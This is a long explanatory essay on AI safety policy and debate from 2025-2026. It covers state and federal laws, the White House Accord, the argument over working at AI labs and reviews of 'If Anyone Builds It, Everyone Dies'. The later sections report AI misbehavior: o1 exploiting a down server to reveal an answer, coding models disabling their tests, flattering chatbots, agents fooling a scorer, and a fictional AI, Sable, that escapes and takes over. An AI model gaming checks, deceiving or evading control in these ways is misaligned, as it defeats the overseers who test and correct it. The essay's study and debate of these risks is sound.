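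New York still went further than California in two ways. It kept the 72-hour deadline, where SB 53 allows 15 days, and it created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee AI developers. An office with its own staff is the kind of institution the first theory predicts. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favorably of the amended act. Bores, who wrote it, lost a congressional primary in 2026 after the AI industry campaigned against him.

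### Audits return to California

SB 53 left out the yearly audit in SB 1047. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405, which OpenAI and Anthropic backed. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, it proposed that the state approve private organizations to certify developers' safety practices. The 2025 version of AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, rules for their conduct, and a way for the public to report misbehavior.

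OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, so its support for these bills is a real change. A register could also make it easier to require audits later, an argument that defenders of evaluators had made against Alfour.

The 2025 version of SB 813 gave developers certified by an auditor a defense against some lawsuits. A developer could welcome regulation with such a provision because it reduced the risk of being sued. Approving or registering auditors does not make a company stop when an audit goes badly.

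Other states have taken up their own bills, including SB 315 in Illinois. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. He withdrew the bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

California has passed AI safety bills in three successive years, so it seems unlikely that passing one weak law makes legislators lose interest. The content of the laws better supports the theory that weak laws replace strong ones, because none of the later laws restored the bans on releasing dangerous models, which were the provisions closest to a pause.

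### Ceilings and floors

Congress could end this argument by preempting the states, which means barring them from making their own rules. Such a law would be a ceiling, because no state could require more, while a federal floor would set a minimum that states could exceed. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an accident, New York would lose its 72-hour deadline under a ceiling but keep it under a floor.

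In 2025 Republicans made the first serious attempt at preemption by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, without offering federal safety rules in exchange. The Future of Life Institute, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against the moratorium, and Amodei publicly opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The Trump administration then tried to act without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override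 conflicting state laws. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, argued each time that only Congress can override state AI laws.

Even so, states can also weaken their AI laws, as Colorado did. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only cause of the change.

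In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and, in exchange, frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

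Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers only developers who use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. The original version would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California and New York had been making progress in these areas, and the bill would have stopped them from building on their own laws. Fiefia, who told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI," thought even a temporary freeze would be too long.

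Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would make the bill's standards a minimum rather than a maximum, so that stricter state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). She also wants audits and disclosure when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. On 22 November, the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

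Industry has a reasonable complaint about floors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small firms. This argument applies less to the FRONTIER Act than to AI law in general, since hardly any small firms train models large enough for the Act to cover.

Whether the bill sets a floor or a ceiling for state laws may matter more to pause campaigners than anything else in it. Under a ceiling, a modest federal law would replace stronger state ones, and a state that wanted to restore SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases might have to persuade a court that Congress had left it room to do so. Under a floor, states could still pass stronger laws, so a modest federal law could still lead toward a pause.

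### Demands that go further

Some people have called directly for a ban instead of starting with modest laws. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

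Ball would not sign the statement because he thought it was too vague for any government to turn into policy and did not define superintelligence. He also asked how scientists could agree that something was safe before anyone had built it. He argued that somebody would need permission to develop superintelligence, probably a group of governments with a monopoly, and he considered that more dangerous than the present competition. Belrose had raised a similar fear of concentrated power in 2023.

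Ball's question about proof is serious, but nuclear operators face a milder version of it under the safety limits Campos described. They can answer it because engineers understand how reactors fail. Nobody understands superintelligence that well, so the prohibition could last a very long time. Many signatories would accept that, but someone who expects great benefits from AI would not.

Ball's complaint about vagueness is stronger if the statement was meant as a bill than if it was meant to show how many different people want a halt. Either Bannon or Bengio would probably have refused to sign a statement with a definition precise enough for a court.

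By contrast, the data-center moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed is concrete enough to enforce, but it regulates buildings rather than training, and Purser had already criticized the unrelated demands attached to it. The bill has not passed, and the November elections have probably not changed its prospects. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 56 seats in the new Senate, where most bills need 60 votes.

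The elections cast doubt on the idea that modest laws have used up political will. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has since proposed giving the government the power to halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. This is narrower than a pause, because it would not stop companies from training such models. But the proposal suggests that two years of transparency laws have not satisfied everyone outside the safety movement.

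### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for any AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

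The accord describes four layers of oversight for each company:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

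Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies for the US committee on foreign investment points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards.

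Trump called the accord "morally binding". Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* collects some reactions. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI companies, summarized it as an agreement not to be regulated and noted that it left out the slower pace of development some signatories had called for earlier that month. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called it "deeply unimpressive" because companies could define safety for themselves and faced no consequences for failing. The safety advocate Jeff Ladish wrote that self-regulation wasn't working. Zuckerberg, who had signed it, called it a starting point for industry-wide standards.

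The accord is a better example of the second theory than any of the state laws. A company can cite it as evidence of oversight without accepting any enforceable duty. The accord suggests that its measures might later become law, but President Biden's administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, and three years later Congress still had not made them compulsory.

The six companies' public endorsement of outside audits may have one practical use, which is to make it harder for them to argue that a law requiring audits is unreasonable. Earlier that month, Amodei had gone further and recommended mandatory transparency and audits for every leading American developer. In 2024 he had told Newsom that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, so legislators can fairly ask him to support such rules now.

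### Where the sides agreed

The two camps have opposed each other less over particular bills than their general arguments suggest.

| | Pause campaigners | Governance groups | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | PauseAI US campaigned for it | Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode sponsored it | Opposed | Opposed the July 2024 version; cautiously favorable in August |
| SB 53 | | Encode sponsored it; Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks it too weak to be a national standard | | Endorsed |
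| RAISE Act | | | Welcomed the amended act | Clark criticized the original fines; the company welcomed the amended act |
| Ten-year ban on state laws | Future of Life Institute opposed it | Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed it | | Opposed |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | | | Backed | Backed |
| Superintelligence statement | Future of Life Institute organized it | | | |
| Data-center moratorium | | Leicht and Purser opposed it, in a personal capacity | | |
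| White House Accord | | | Signed | Signed |

SB 1047 is the clearest case of cooperation. Governance groups drafted and sponsored it, and pause campaigners asked voters to call their representatives. Both groups could support the bill without giving up their views, because it would have built institutions and let a court stop a dangerous release. A bill that only requires disclosure offers pause campaigners much less.

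Some governance groups have also moved closer to the campaigners. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, covered the accord alongside the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. The Alliance for Secure AI, a bipartisan nonprofit known for a middle-ground approach, asked Congress in June 2026 for a federal floor that states could exceed. That November it joined other nonprofits in suing several leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to freeze their new models. They sued under California's unfair competition law, which is much older than any of the AI bills.

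## Whether people who fear catastrophe should work at AI companies

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had studied AI risk, to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. He feared the technology AI companies were building but thought he could do more good by influencing how Claude behaves than by staying away. Holly Elmore replied "Sellout" and called his published reasons "grade A cope", slang for a rationalization. She has told effective altruists that she won't be friends with anyone who works for an AI lab, though she will help people who want to leave.

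Elmore's accusation is about Carlsmith's motives, which nobody but Carlsmith can check. The job presumably paid well, but he could still be right about where he is useful. A larger dispute followed in 2026 over whether the world becomes safer or more dangerous when people who fear catastrophe leave AI companies.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were gambling with people's lives by racing toward AI that could improve itself. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), Coxon had joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety, and he left two months before he would have owned any of its shares.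 He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

Antonin put the post's views at more than 115 million, while Alberto counted 140 million in *The Singularity Paradox*. A New York Times report in The Irish Times, based on interviews with a dozen employees of several AI companies, describes how staff reacted. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. Staff urged executives to pause, and Altman told OpenAI's employees that he was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier that Saturday. Senators as far apart politically as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations.

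Coxon plainly drew attention to the danger, but his other effects are harder to identify. The attack on Hugging Face in July had already prompted employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to meet and discuss what to do. That month, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had also asked the US government to help develop ways to deliberately pace AI development, in a letter that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their training before Coxon resigned.

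Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at Anthropic. He leads an alignment team there, which works on making an AI system's aims match what its makers intend. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

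Amodei was less direct. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) recounts a television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei answered that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost at once.

### "Against SURA"

On 31 October 2026 Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the view that anyone who fears a catastrophe must stop helping to cause it, whatever others do. Under this view, a worried company should stop even if its rivals continue. Its worried employees should quit, even if they work on alignment or think their company is better than its competitors. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects China to continue.

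Alexander sorts the strategies into two groups. Plan A is to work for a global pause. Plan C covers everything else, and its most hopeful version relies on companies whose leaders and staff take alignment seriously. Such a company would build very powerful AI before its competitors, use its lead to make the system safe, and release it only when a less careful rival was about to catch up.

Mowshowitz summarizes Alexander's argument in a reply published on 2 November. Alexander thinks Plan A is the better plan but will probably fail, so people should campaign for it while preparing for Plan C. He argues that a campaign for resignations damages Plan C without helping Plan A. If worried employees leave and governments still do not agree on a pause, other people will build superintelligence without them. If a careful company stops and its rivals do not, it loses the lead it meant to use for alignment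 work. Alexander also claims that such a campaign makes a global pause less likely.

Mowshowitz thought Alexander's strongest point was that a global pause is the best plan but will probably fail, so many of the good outcomes would come from Plan C. He agreed that the world should prepare for both plans, but did not think this obviously applied to each person or group. He disagreed with Alexander about the effects of individual actions, arguing that Plan C would suffer if every worried person left, but that one more resignation would not necessarily hurt it. He suspected that reasonable pressure to stop helps Plan C too, and thought it obvious that people who quit while raising the alarm help the case for a pause. He also denied Alexander's claim that effective altruists and people in related intellectual circles had reached a consensus in favor of SURA.

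The disagreement is partly about who holds the view that Alexander attacks. Elmore comes close to it, since she condemns people for working at AI companies whatever their role. Many others only want companies to stop temporarily or under certain conditions. Irving (2026) complained in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander admitted this only deep into his essay.

### Whether a careful company would have time

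Plan C needs a company with a long enough lead over its rivals to solve a problem that nobody has solved. Alexander put the overall chance of doom at 25 percent, and thought a really good version of Plan C had a better than 90 percent chance of working. Alexander expects reality to be much worse than that version, so the 90 percent figure is not a forecast for Anthropic or any other company.

Oliver Habryka found even the conditional estimate "extremely wild". He could not believe that one group would solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months and then settle the world's future. He objected to Alexander and his friends betting everything on building such a powerful system themselves. Habryka also thought a country should be willing to risk war to stop a foreign lab from building superintelligence. Alexander answered that this would matter only in the small fraction of cases where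 the American government took alignment very seriously and China did not.

The lead may be much shorter than Habryka supposed. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique posted on LessWrong on 29 November, infers Anthropic's plan from its behavior. According to CA23, Anthropic intends to:

1. race to the most capable AI that it thinks it can control;
2. pause and use up its lead on alignment research;
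3. let AI systems finish improving themselves, and gamble on using the result for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would end the danger from everyone else's AI.

CA23 argues that the plan is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month to use in the second step. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If he is right, Anthropic has had a useful lead before and has been willing to give up some of it. But a lead of a few months in 2026 does not guarantee one when the company most needs it, and any lead it gives up earlier will not be available then.

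CA23 also gives the best reasons for Anthropic's approach. Hardly anyone has a more complete plan for protecting humanity from AI. If the risk from misaligned AI were negligible, racing might be the best plan. Anthropic's models seem better behaved than OpenAI's, its commercial success gives it influence over policy, and it has probably led competitors to improve some of their safety practices. Most of these arguments could justify working at Anthropic even if the final stage of its plan is a bad gamble.

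Other critics objected to the idea that the careful company should win the race. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, had said in September that "You can't do safety from second place." Shapira (2026), in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, lists the remark among the references for his interview. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* asks why a sudden leap in AI abilities would make everyone safer just because it happened first at Anthropic.

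Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum who has admired Alexander since his teens, made a similar point in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compared Plan C with a domineering post by an American technology entrepreneur and concluded that both relied on the same reasoning: AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and the good guys must therefore build it first.

Alexander replied that he would much rather not race. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a mutual pause, and his second is for the companies that care most about alignment to arrange a pause among themselves. These preferences distinguish him from someone who wants America to dominate. But if both kinds of pause fail, he and such a person would give a careful American company much the same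 advice, so Buterin's comparison still applies to the case Alexander thinks most likely.

The belief that rivals are dangerous may also make a pause harder to arrange. On 1 December, Zarkesh, a researcher who had left Anthropic about three months earlier, wrote an open letter to his former colleagues. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员*, a Chinese report on the letter, he was no longer sure that Anthropic's existence improved the world. He thought Anthropic kept advancing AI largely because it trusted nobody else to lead, and that this gave its staff a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. He admitted that he had himself been too prejudiced against Altman. He still praised Anthropic's research and its work on regulation.

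### A stop that can end

Irving's proposal would avoid some of the damage that Alexander fears. A leading company would announce that it had stopped training its most advanced models, and perhaps also stopped running smaller experiments meant to increase their abilities. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, then invite other companies and governments to help adapt and strengthen the definition. It would move the affected staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If nobody else paused, it would resume.

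This limits how much of its lead the company can lose. Irving also thinks his plan may be easier than the mutual pause that campaigners requested in March 2026. To keep a mutual-pause promise, a company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Under Irving's plan, the company can stop first and make that judgment later, when it decides whether enough rivals have joined to justify staying stopped.

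Anthropic came fairly close to this on 30 November, when it disclosed that it had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. It was also moving more than a hundred employees to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But it did not make the delay's length depend on its rivals, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training was due to start or when it actually starts.

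### The trade-off in numbers

Some invented numbers help to show why people who agree about the effects of a campaign can still disagree about whether to run it. Let *p* be the chance of a global pause, *a* the chance of a good outcome with a pause, and *c* the chance of a good outcome without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Suppose that a campaign for unilateral stops and resignations adds *d* to the chance of a pause. It also takes *e* from the chance of a good outcome without one, because careful companies lose time or people. The overall chance becomes

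(*p* + *d*)*a* + (1 − *p* − *d*)(*c* − *e*).

The campaign is worthwhile if this is higher than before, which simplifies to

*d*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p* − *d*)*e*.

The left side is the benefit of making a pause more likely, and the right side is the harm done if no pause happens. In an illustrative case, the chance of a pause is 10 percent (*p* = 0.10), the chance of a good outcome with a pause is 90 percent (*a* = 0.90), and a campaign makes a pause 2 percentage points more likely (*d* = 0.02).

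| Chance of a good outcome without a pause (*c*) | Benefit of the campaign, *d*(*a* − *c*) | The campaign pays if *e* is below | That limit as a share of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.006 | about 0.007 | about 1 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | about 0.018 | about 18 percent |

Someone who gives the world a 10 percent chance of survival without a pause should accept the campaign even if it removes almost a fifth of that chance, while someone who puts the chance at 60 percent should reject the campaign if it removes more than about a hundredth of it. Alexander is even more optimistic. Combining his 25 percent chance of doom with the *p* and *a* used here gives a *c* of about 0.73 and lowers the limit on *e* to about 0.004.

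People who are pessimistic about the companies will see resignations much more favorably, even if they agree with others about tactics. Mowshowitz lists several reasons why someone might put the chance of doom above 90 percent without a pause: current methods may not work on superintelligence, companies may carry out even a sound plan badly, or they may solve alignment and then do something disastrous with the AI systems they control. He is not fully convinced, but he thinks people who are convinced have good arguments.

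The participants also disagree about whether *d* and *e* are positive. If Alexander is right that urging people to quit makes a global pause less likely, *d* is negative, and the campaign fails for both the optimist and the pessimist. If pressure to stop helps careful companies even without a pause, as Mowshowitz suspects, *e* is negative, and the campaign is worthwhile for both of them as long as it also makes a pause more likely.

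Nobody has measured either quantity. Coxon's resignation is some evidence that *d* can be positive, because it persuaded people with power to discuss slowing down. His departure probably did little harm to alignment research, since he worked on making models more capable. A leading alignment researcher's resignation could have quite different effects.

The calculation also treats a good outcome next year and one in forty years as equal, although people would die waiting for treatments that AI might help discover. It counts only a global pause and leaves out Alexander's second choice, a pause among the most careful companies.

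Its largest omission is the possibility of a duty not to take part. Someone may believe it is wrong to help build a machine that could kill everyone, even if refusing makes that outcome slightly more likely. Mowshowitz does not generally think in terms of such duties, but he called this work "rather deontologically evil", meaning that it breaks a moral rule whatever its results. He accepted that the benefits might sometimes justify it, but rejected the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway. He was also appalled that Alexander had compared working on such systems with using a company's products.

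A duty of this kind applies to a person's own job and does not establish that she should campaign for others to resign. She could refuse to work for Anthropic and still believe that a mass departure of its safety staff would make a catastrophe more likely.

### Staying in order to object

The case for staying is strongest for alignment researchers. In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) responds to people who think today's alignment methods may do harm because they let companies release models sooner and make a frightening but survivable accident less likely, yet might not work on superintelligence. Halberstadt thinks researchers can fairly debate this concern, but he considers it a poor reason to refuse a job. Plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and he expects that whoever takes the job instead will not care about extinction. He advises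 researchers to announce their red lines before they start and to resign together if the company crosses one.

Halberstadt's argument applies better to Carlsmith than to Coxon, who did not work on alignment. It also depends on who would otherwise take the job. Anthropic attracts many applicants who fear a catastrophe, so if one turned down a job, another would probably take it and do the same work. In that case, taking the job changes little, for better or worse.

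In *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, his follow-up to the SURA essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander proposes that worried employees use their power by forming unions or looser groups. American law protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers, and it bars companies from firing them for belonging to the group or planning demands together. They could strike over whistleblower protections, audits or safety team staffing, since these are also workplace matters. They might lose their legal protection if they struck over anything else, but Alexander thinks companies would hesitate to fire top researchers because they are so hard to replace.

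This seems to conflict with Halberstadt's claim that a company can easily find someone just as good. Both may be right about different employees, since a company can fill one junior post more easily than it can replace a dozen of its best researchers at once. But if those researchers are nearly irreplaceable, their resignations would also slow the company down, which weakens Alexander's case against quitting.

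Unions might also make a mutual pause easier. Executives fear that an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law, according to The Irish Times, but Alexander expects deals between groups of employees to get less scrutiny. He imagines OpenAI ordering its researchers to adopt a design that makes a model harder to monitor, because otherwise Anthropic would adopt it first. The researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike rather than build it. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, announced two days after Coxon resigned, already helps employees who want to hold companies to their safety commitments.

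Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff should object loudly and sometimes quit and speak out. He thinks this works because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear losing talent if staff decide their employer is the villain.

His example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had quietly circulated and that later leaked. Under the bill, the commerce secretary could have halted a model's training only by personally taking a detailed case to a single federal court and proving an imminent risk, and the order would have expired after 45 days. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the draft in a list of criticisms of Anthropic, along with $500 billion in deals for computing power and the weaker scaling policy. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic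 Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos, applying strict filters on biology and supporting SB 53.

Soares isn't sure whether it is moral to build superintelligence, which he thinks threatens everyone's life, because one expects to do it more safely than a competitor. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, an employee who stays at Anthropic because a global pause looks impossible should object when the company promotes the draft bill, which would make a pause harder to impose. Her objection will carry more weight if Anthropic believes she might leave, and Coxon has shown that some employees will.

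## How safety researchers received "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a catastrophe is close to certain without a pause in AI development. They wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on 16 September 2025, for people who had never followed the subject. People who had followed it for years also reviewed the book, and many of them thought the title claimed too much but still wanted others to read it.

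### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, by which they mean AI that is smarter than humans at everything. Their argument has five steps:

1. Engineers grow AI systems rather than design them, so nobody can read a finished network and work out how it will behave, much as nobody can predict a person's character from their DNA.
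2. Training does not fix a system's goals. Evolution favored humans who had more children, but people still invented birth control. An AI that developers reward for one result may likewise acquire several drives that produce this result in training and something else outside it.
3. A superintelligence with other goals would win. It would not need to hate anyone. People use resources that it could put to other uses, and they might switch it off or build a rival.
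4. There is no second try. Developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but nobody would be left to learn from the failure of one that could take over the world. The problem is like launching a space probe that engineers cannot repair in flight.
5. Governments must therefore halt development everywhere, by treaty.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite OpenAI's o1 model as one example from real systems. During a hacking exercise, o1 found that the server it was supposed to attack was not running, so it started the server in a way that revealed the answer. They think that training a system to succeed at tasks also trains it to pursue success in ways nobody planned.

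The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable. Its makers give it a new way to think on many processors at once and leave it running overnight. It works out how to escape, gathers resources and eventually takes control of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares kept Sable from improving itself much until humans had already lost, because they wanted to show that their argument does not depend on a sudden leap in intelligence.

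Under the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose, international monitors would have to oversee anyone who owned more than eight of 2024's most powerful graphics processors (GPUs), as Collier notes in *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk magazine. Companies were then training each leading model on tens of thousands of these chips. A limit more than a thousand times lower would leave a wide margin for better algorithms, which let developers do more with fewer chips. Governments would also move large stocks of chips to monitored sites, outlaw research that could lead to superintelligence and, if necessary, disable data centers that defied the treaty. People could keep using existing chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares ask unconvinced readers to at least support preparing for a halt, in case stronger evidence appears.

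### Evolution and alien goals

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called the book's treatment of evolution excellent, although he thought it left out several ways in which training differs from evolution. Mowshowitz reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, called the parallels with evolution quite bad in a short review on X.

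MacAskill argued that developers can test a model in many different situations, then retrain it if they find bad behavior before release. Evolution, by contrast, shaped human desires without any test of how people would behave once they had contraceptives. A LessWrong reader replied that developers cannot test a model in the environments that matter, because they cannot safely give it a real chance to seize power, and a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test.

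MacAskill also saw plenty of evidence that AI systems do things their users don't want, but little that they would try to take over. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has since made the evidence of unwanted behavior much more alarming. It adds less to the evidence that AI systems would try to take over, because METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool an automatic scorer.

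Collier doubted that an AI's goals would be so alien. Today's models learn from human writing, and she thought they might absorb human values from it. In her view, chatbots that flatter users into dependence do so for an ordinary reason, which is that flattery keeps people coming back. Yudkowsky and Soares had cited Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier answered that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and hardly ever behaved like that. She thought the book should have mentioned that developers can now mostly prevent such behavior.

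Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He doubted that Collier or anyone else knew what Sydney's motives were, or whether it had any. He also listed newer failures, such as a chatbot calling itself "Mecha Hitler", users whose delusions had grown worse, and coding models that quietly disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Companies seem able to suppress a particular kind of misbehavior once they notice it, but Harms's list suggests that they have been less successful at preventing new kinds.

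Collier also complained that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. She asked why the book spends so long on how people build AI now if the danger doesn't depend on it. Harms agreed that it doesn't, but said the description shows readers how little anyone understands today's systems. He also said he could not remember Yudkowsky ever being optimistic about programming the right values by hand.

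Collier's stronger objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares use evidence selectively. They cannot fairly treat a chatbot's bad behavior as a sign of what superintelligence will be like and dismiss its good behavior. The age of their argument is a weaker objection, because the same argument can be right about two different technologies.

### Sudden or gradual progress

Collier thought the book's case depended on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster until one surpasses all of humanity. She found only two sentences about this in the introduction and no defense of it. If progress is gradual, she argued, developers will have more than one chance to get alignment right. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would take almost no time to go from the abilities of a village idiot to those of Einstein, but it had already spent years between the two.

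Harms replied by comparing the problem to deflecting an asteroid. A space agency that detects an asteroid late may know a great deal about spacecraft and still have only one chance to deflect it. Harms argued that developers would learn something from a weak AI that tried and failed to seize power, but would still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed. He thought slow progress would help and wanted regulation to bring it about, but he did not think it would give developers a second try.

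Collier conceded in the comments that she had chosen the most extreme version of her claim and that it was inaccurate. She still thought the book's story needed a sharp break between Sable and earlier systems, because Sable makes its plan in a single night. Another commenter replied that she had several details wrong. For example, Sable's designers gave it its private language for reasoning, so Sable did not invent it. But the commenter accepted that someone could reasonably call the story discontinuous.

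Collier's reply also contained a stronger objection. Harms had defined the "it" in the title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. By that definition a failure is final, but Collier doubted that every misaligned superintelligence would be that capable. She thought AI might surpass human experts long before it could defeat everyone, and that what happened in between would depend on how people and other AI systems responded. The biologists she had asked were extremely skeptical that an AI could do the biological engineering in AI takeover stories without many slow experiments.

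Gary Marcus similarly thought a superintelligence might beat humanity but would not necessarily do so. Mowshowitz disagreed, but added that anyone who thinks the AI has a large chance of winning already has enough reason not to build it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander had a different complaint about Sable. According to Mowshowitz's own *Book Review*, Alexander worried that the story sounded like science fiction and relied too heavily on Sable's new way of thinking on many processors. Mowshowitz pointed out that Google DeepMind's Deep Think already showed signs of this technique. Shlegeris thought that a real company would have added the processors gradually, but that an incautious one would probably have lost control anyway.

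Even the gradualists expect rapid change. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI systems can do all AI research, they will make three to five years of progress, at today's rate, in one year. He puts the chance of a much larger jump at 10 to 20 percent. If his best guess is right, developers would have months between generations of AI, enough time to learn from some mistakes but not all.

### Whether AI can help to align AI

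Shlegeris is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's methods in a world like today's. But he expects the world to be different by then. Fairly powerful AI systems may have existed for years, and researchers may have had much more practice with systems that do harmful things nobody intended. The conclusion that everyone will die depends on the assumption that none of these changes will matter. Shlegeris doesn't accept that assumption, and he complained that Yudkowsky and Soares say almost nothing about it.

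One of the changes Shlegeris has in mind is that AI systems could do alignment research themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people with plans like this to alchemists who promised to turn lead into gold. Shlegeris thought they had answered only the naive versions of the plan, though he admitted that its best advocates had mostly not published theirs. A reader replied that this asked too much of the book, and that Shlegeris was hoping to get from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years.

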